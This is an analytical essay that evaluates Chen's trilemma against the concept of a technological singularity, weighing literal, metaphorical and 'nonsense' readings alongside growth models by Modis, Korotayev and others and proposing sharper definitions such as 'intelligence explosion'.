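*A Trilemma for the Singularitarian*, by M. Chen, published in *Philosophy & Technology* in 2023, is the fullest published attack on the concept. It criticises people who believe that a technological singularity is likely soon and that we should act to make it beneficial, or at least harmless. According to Chen, there are three possibilities. If they mean the word literally, the singularity is an artefact of the mathematics that probably never occurs in nature. If they mean it as a metaphor, the evidence fits equally well with a rival account in which progress levels off. If they mean neither, the word is nonsense and so are both beliefs. Chen concludes that researchers should drop the concept and work on real problems.

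### Taken literally

Chen compares the literal singularity to water circling a drain. In the simplest formula, the water's speed is inversely proportional to its distance from the centre, so it is infinite at the centre. If the water moves at 10 centimetres per second at a distance of 10 centimetres, the formula gives one metre per second at one centimetre, and the speed of light at a fraction of an atom's width. Real water never gets near that speed, because friction makes the core of a whirlpool turn like a solid wheel.

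Chen is right that the infinity is only in the formula. But the whirlpool is real, and farther from the centre the formula describes it quite well. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defends models of explosive growth in the same way: a model may hold over a finite range and fail before its singular date. Ord suggests adding a term that is negligible at first and takes over near some ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, the worked example dA/dt = 0.1A² becomes

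dA/dt = 0.1A² × (1 − A²/1,000,000)

The factor in brackets stays above 0.99 until A reaches 100, so the two versions are hard to tell apart up to that point. In year 10, when the original becomes infinite, the new version is at about 834. Ten days later it is within about 0.1 percent of its ceiling of 1,000. The new version removes the infinity but keeps nearly all of the explosive growth up to 1,000. An exponential that starts at the same rate would take 69 years to reach 1,000.

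Chen attributes a similar view to Chalmers, on which growth stops short of infinity but goes far enough to be worrying. Chen objects that anyone who holds this view must either admit that the singularity will never occur or fall back on the metaphor.

Chen's trilemma leaves out Chalmers's view because it treats "literal" as though it meant "mathematically infinite". In his reply to commentators, Chalmers defines a singularity as a rapid rise to superintelligence. This is a literal claim about machines, and it requires only a large finite rise. The name began as a metaphor, but so did "electric current", which is now used literally.

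### Taken as a metaphor

Chen assumes that people who use "singularity" as a metaphor rely on an argument from acceleration, which Eden and colleagues set out in 2012. The argument is that technological progress has long been speeding up, that there are good reasons to expect this to continue for several decades, and that if it does, it will transform people's bodies, minds and societies. Chen disputes the second step. Records of transistor counts and computer memory fit an exponential curve, but they also fit the early part of an S-curve, which rises steeply and then levels off.

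The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis is the main advocate of S-curves. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth is logistic, with a speed proportional both to the growth already achieved and to the growth still to come. When a logistic curve is at 1 percent of its ceiling, the matching exponential is only about 1 percent higher, and at 13 percent of the ceiling it is 15 percent higher. In the table, all three curves start at 1 and at first double almost every year.

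| Year | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling of 1,000 | Logistic, ceiling of 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 999 | about 512,000 |
| 30 | about 1 billion | 1,000 | about 999,000 |

Nobody could tell these curves apart in the first five years using measurements as rough as those of AI progress. Chen is therefore right that such records do not establish endless exponential growth, but they do not establish a nearby ceiling either. All three curves pass 100 within seven years. An S-curve rules out infinite growth and endless acceleration, but it rules out superintelligence or an intelligence explosion only if its ceiling is low.

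Modis argued that the ceilings on growth are usually low. He thought that a growth process could not seriously affect society before reaching about a tenth of its final size, and compared a process at an earlier stage to a seedling that a rabbit may still eat. An exponential should therefore have only about a tenfold rise left by the time we notice it. Computer chips are a counterexample. Around 1990 the best processors had about a million transistors and were already changing how banks and offices worked, yet the best chips of 2022 had roughly a hundred thousand times as many.

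His forecasts have a mixed record. A curve he fitted to American AIDS deaths up to 1988 correctly showed them levelling off at a little over 2 percent of all deaths in the mid-1990s. He expected the number of transistors on a chip to double at most three more times after 2012. The best chips then had fewer than ten billion, so his ceiling was below 80 billion, but by 2022 the best had 114 billion. He also thought that Internet use in the United States had peaked at 72 percent of the population, but more than 90 percent of Americans are now online.

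Chen acknowledges that fitting programs tend to underestimate ceilings, but denies that failed fits count against the law of logistic growth, since the fault may lie with the program, the forecaster or the data. That is possible in any one case, but if the law is only that growth will level off eventually, at a height nobody can determine beforehand, it gives little reason to expect levelling off before machines surpass people.

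### Milestones and the dates 2027 and 2029

Modis also looked for a slowdown in the history of the universe. He collected 302 events from fifteen timelines and grouped them into 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, and assumed that all 28 were equally important. A milestone therefore counts as bringing more change the sooner the next one follows. He then fitted two curves to the amount of change per milestone and used them to predict when the next five would occur.

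| Milestone | Logistic fit | Exponential fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2033 | 2009 |
| 30 | 2078 | 2015 |
| 31 | 2146 | 2018 |
| 32 | 2270 | 2020 |
| 33 | 2515 | 2021 |

The fit is exponential in the number of milestones, not in years. Change roughly doubles from each milestone to the next, so the wait between milestones roughly halves, as in the series of speed doublings, and the fit has a singular date. It predicts a new milestone every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later.

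In a later update in *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the milestones due by 2018 on the exponential trend did not appear, and takes this as confirmation that progress is slowing. The runaway version has failed, but the logistic version has not yet been tested much, because its next milestone is due around 2033. Modis suggests that this could be a cluster of achievements in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. His method would count even the arrival of superintelligence as one milestone, no more important than the others, so a slower sequence of milestones would not show that superintelligence is unlikely.

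The data are also weak, as Modis admitted in 2012. One timeline came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, analysed an earlier version of the list, which Kurzweil had used for a chart in *The Singularity Is Near*. Dividing one by the number of years between milestones gives the number of milestones per year. Korotayev found that this rate closely follows

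2.054 / (2029 − t)

where t is the year. Two centuries before 2029, the formula gives about one milestone per century, and 2,000 years before, about one per millennium. The physicist Alexander Panov had compiled a separate list from entirely different sources, and it gives almost the same curve with a singular date of 2027. Kurzweil called the acceleration exponential, but an exponential fits his chart much worse. So this chart does have a singular date, although his forecast of 2045 comes from a different curve.

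A close fit does not show that the acceleration is real. Suppose a historian picks one great event from each of these times: a million, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago. The gap after each event is nine-tenths of its age, so the rate of events rises along a perfect hyperbola, and its singular date is today. People who remember recent events better than distant ones could easily produce such a list. Modis raised this doubt about his own work after someone told him that Facebook was as important as the Internet, and he wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed.

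Korotayev (2020), in *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, accepts that biased perception can produce a hyperbola but concludes that most of the pattern comes from real acceleration. In 2018 he pointed out that world population, which doesn't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, followed the same kind of curve. A better test would be to use milestone lists compiled in the past. A list compiled in 1900 should also give a singular date near 2027 if the acceleration is real, but a date close to 1900 if the pattern comes from biased memory.

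Even if the curve is sound, it doesn't show what happens near its singular date. In 2018 Korotayev interpreted such dates as turning points towards slower growth. Population growth had stopped following its hyperbola in the early 1970s, about half a century before the singular date in von Foerster's formula, and he thought development in general had begun to slow too. *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also expects the trend to break down soon, but notes that on a planet with different energy resources, it might have ended one step earlier or later.

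Seven years later Korotayev co-authored nearly the opposite reading. In *The world is on the edge of the era of technological singularity* (2025), Akaev, Ilyin and Korotayev put the probability of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027–2029 "close to one", because those years coincide with the singular dates. They expect a period of fundamental change in human evolution to follow. The dates support neither a slowdown nor imminent AGI, though there may be good independent evidence for either. Chen uses Korotayev's earlier reading to argue against the singularity, but it therefore adds little to the separate evidence that some growth rates have fallen.

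### Nonsense, incoherence and verification

Chen's case for calling the concept nonsense is much shorter. Chen cites the phrase "rapture of the nerds", from a novel by Ken MacLeod, and the philosopher Karl Popper's rule that observation must be able to refute a scientific hypothesis. Chen argues that if the word "singularity" is nonsense, no observation can refute a prediction that contains it, so the prediction is pseudoscience. This argument assumes that the word is nonsense without showing it. Popper also meant his rule to separate science from other kinds of statement, many of which make sense.

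Other critics treat the claim as meaningful. Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions behind it lack support, an argument that would be impossible if the claim meant nothing.

The computer scientist Nick Szabo used the word "incoherent" in a blog post where he also called the singularity a basically religious idea. His first reason was that the matter we can reach grows at most with the cube of time, so every exponential must eventually flatten. He also asked why anyone would call it a singularity if it is, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks said, a period and not a point. He argued that if a singularity is whatever we cannot predict, the stock market is a singularity that never ends.

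None of these points shows that the notion is contradictory. The physical argument concerns the very long run, and Lloyd's limits allow more than a hundred further doublings of computing speed. Brooks's description of the singularity as a "period" shows that the name fits badly. The stock market example is a good objection to a loose definition, but as a reader replied to Szabo, people can predict some things about the market, such as roughly how much prices swing. Vinge's strong claim was that even general predictions of this kind would fail.

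In his most substantial argument, Szabo doubted that general intelligence exists and expected specialized machines to beat any general one in the marketplace, as calculators beat people at arithmetic. Chen similarly argues that general intelligence involves many processes, each needing its own research, so progress should slow as researchers discover more of them. These are claims about how AI develops, so evidence can bear on them. So far most of it is against them, since the same general-purpose models now write software, prove theorems and answer questions about medicine. But these models still fail at some tasks that people find easy, which is the kind of unevenness Szabo described.

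The physicist Sascha Vongehr makes a more careful version of the charge that the singularity is untestable. In *Singularity: Nothing Unusual Except For Global Suicide*, he separates an "infinite singularity", in which something measurable such as computing speed becomes infinite, from a "horizon singularity", a threshold beyond which the future is fundamentally harder to predict. He rejects the infinite kind because nobody could verify it, rather than because it can be disproved.

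No measurement could confirm that a quantity is infinite, but a prediction with a date is easy to refute once the date has passed, as von Foerster's was. Vongehr's objection is much stronger when the prediction has no date. The claim that computing speed will become infinite "some day" can never be refuted, because there is always a later day, and no finite record can confirm it.

His argument against the horizon kind is that AI will evolve together with its environment, as everything else does, so there is no reason to expect a new kind of unpredictability. He notes that robots already build robots better than people can, and that nothing mysterious has followed. This answers people who infer unpredictability from self-improvement alone, but it does not address Vinge's further premise that only an equal mind can predict a mind.

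### Which charges succeed

The clearest contradiction comes from mixing senses of "singularity". The claim that technology will grow exponentially and become infinite in 2045 is contradictory, although each half is consistent by itself.

| Sense | Contradictory? | Physically impossible? | Untestable? | Too vague? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite growth | No | Very probably for computing speed, but not for every measure | Only without a date | Only if nobody names the quantity |
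| Intelligence explosion | No | Not by any known law | No, given a time limit | Yes, until someone defines "rapid" and a measure of capability |
| Superintelligence | No | Not by any known law | No | Only in borderline cases |
| Unpredictability | No, but the strong claim undermines the argument for it | No, but known physical limits already allow some predictions | Partly, since tests must wait until afterwards | Yes, until someone says what is unpredictable |
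| Acceleration | No | Only if it never ends | No, if growth rates must rise | Yes, until someone sets a threshold |

The exception for infinite growth covers measures such as METR's time horizon, which could become infinite without anything physically infinite happening. The unpredictability sense is vague about what becomes unpredictable. Tim Tyler points out in *The Singularity is Nonsense* that some things become unpredictable within seconds while others remain predictable for billions of years, so there is no single date after which prediction fails. Anyone defending this sense has to say which forecasts will fail.

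Vagueness is the most successful objection to the notion, but also the easiest to fix. Suppose we define an intelligence explosion as a hundredfold rise within five years in the difficulty of the research problems that AI can solve, measured on a scale everyone agreed on beforehand. People could still dispute whether the scale measures intelligence, but they could check whether the rise had happened. The term "singularity" also has five senses, which is a separate problem, but a word can have several senses and still be meaningful. "Bank", for example, can mean the side of a river or a place to keep money.

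### Whether to drop the word

Tyler would keep the idea but call it an "intelligence explosion", Good's older term. He argues that no point on an exponential curve is special, and that machines will overtake people gradually, because people differ in ability and machines are better at some things than at others. So nobody will look back and name the date of the singularity.

Chen also wants to drop the concept, but concedes that machines with superhuman intelligence could still appear, and so keeps the superintelligence sense under another name. Chen compares Hanson, who applies "singularity" to the rise of farming and industry, to Humpty Dumpty, who made words mean whatever he liked. But Hanson says exactly what he means and gives doubling times, and Chen's suggested replacement, "an overwhelming departure from prior trends", is Hanson's own definition.

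There is a good practical case for dropping the word "singularity", since it suggests an infinity that most of its users do not believe in. But no single replacement would fit all its uses. "Intelligence explosion" fits everything Chalmers argues for, though it would misdescribe both Kurzweil's smooth acceleration and a superintelligence that engineers took two centuries to build.
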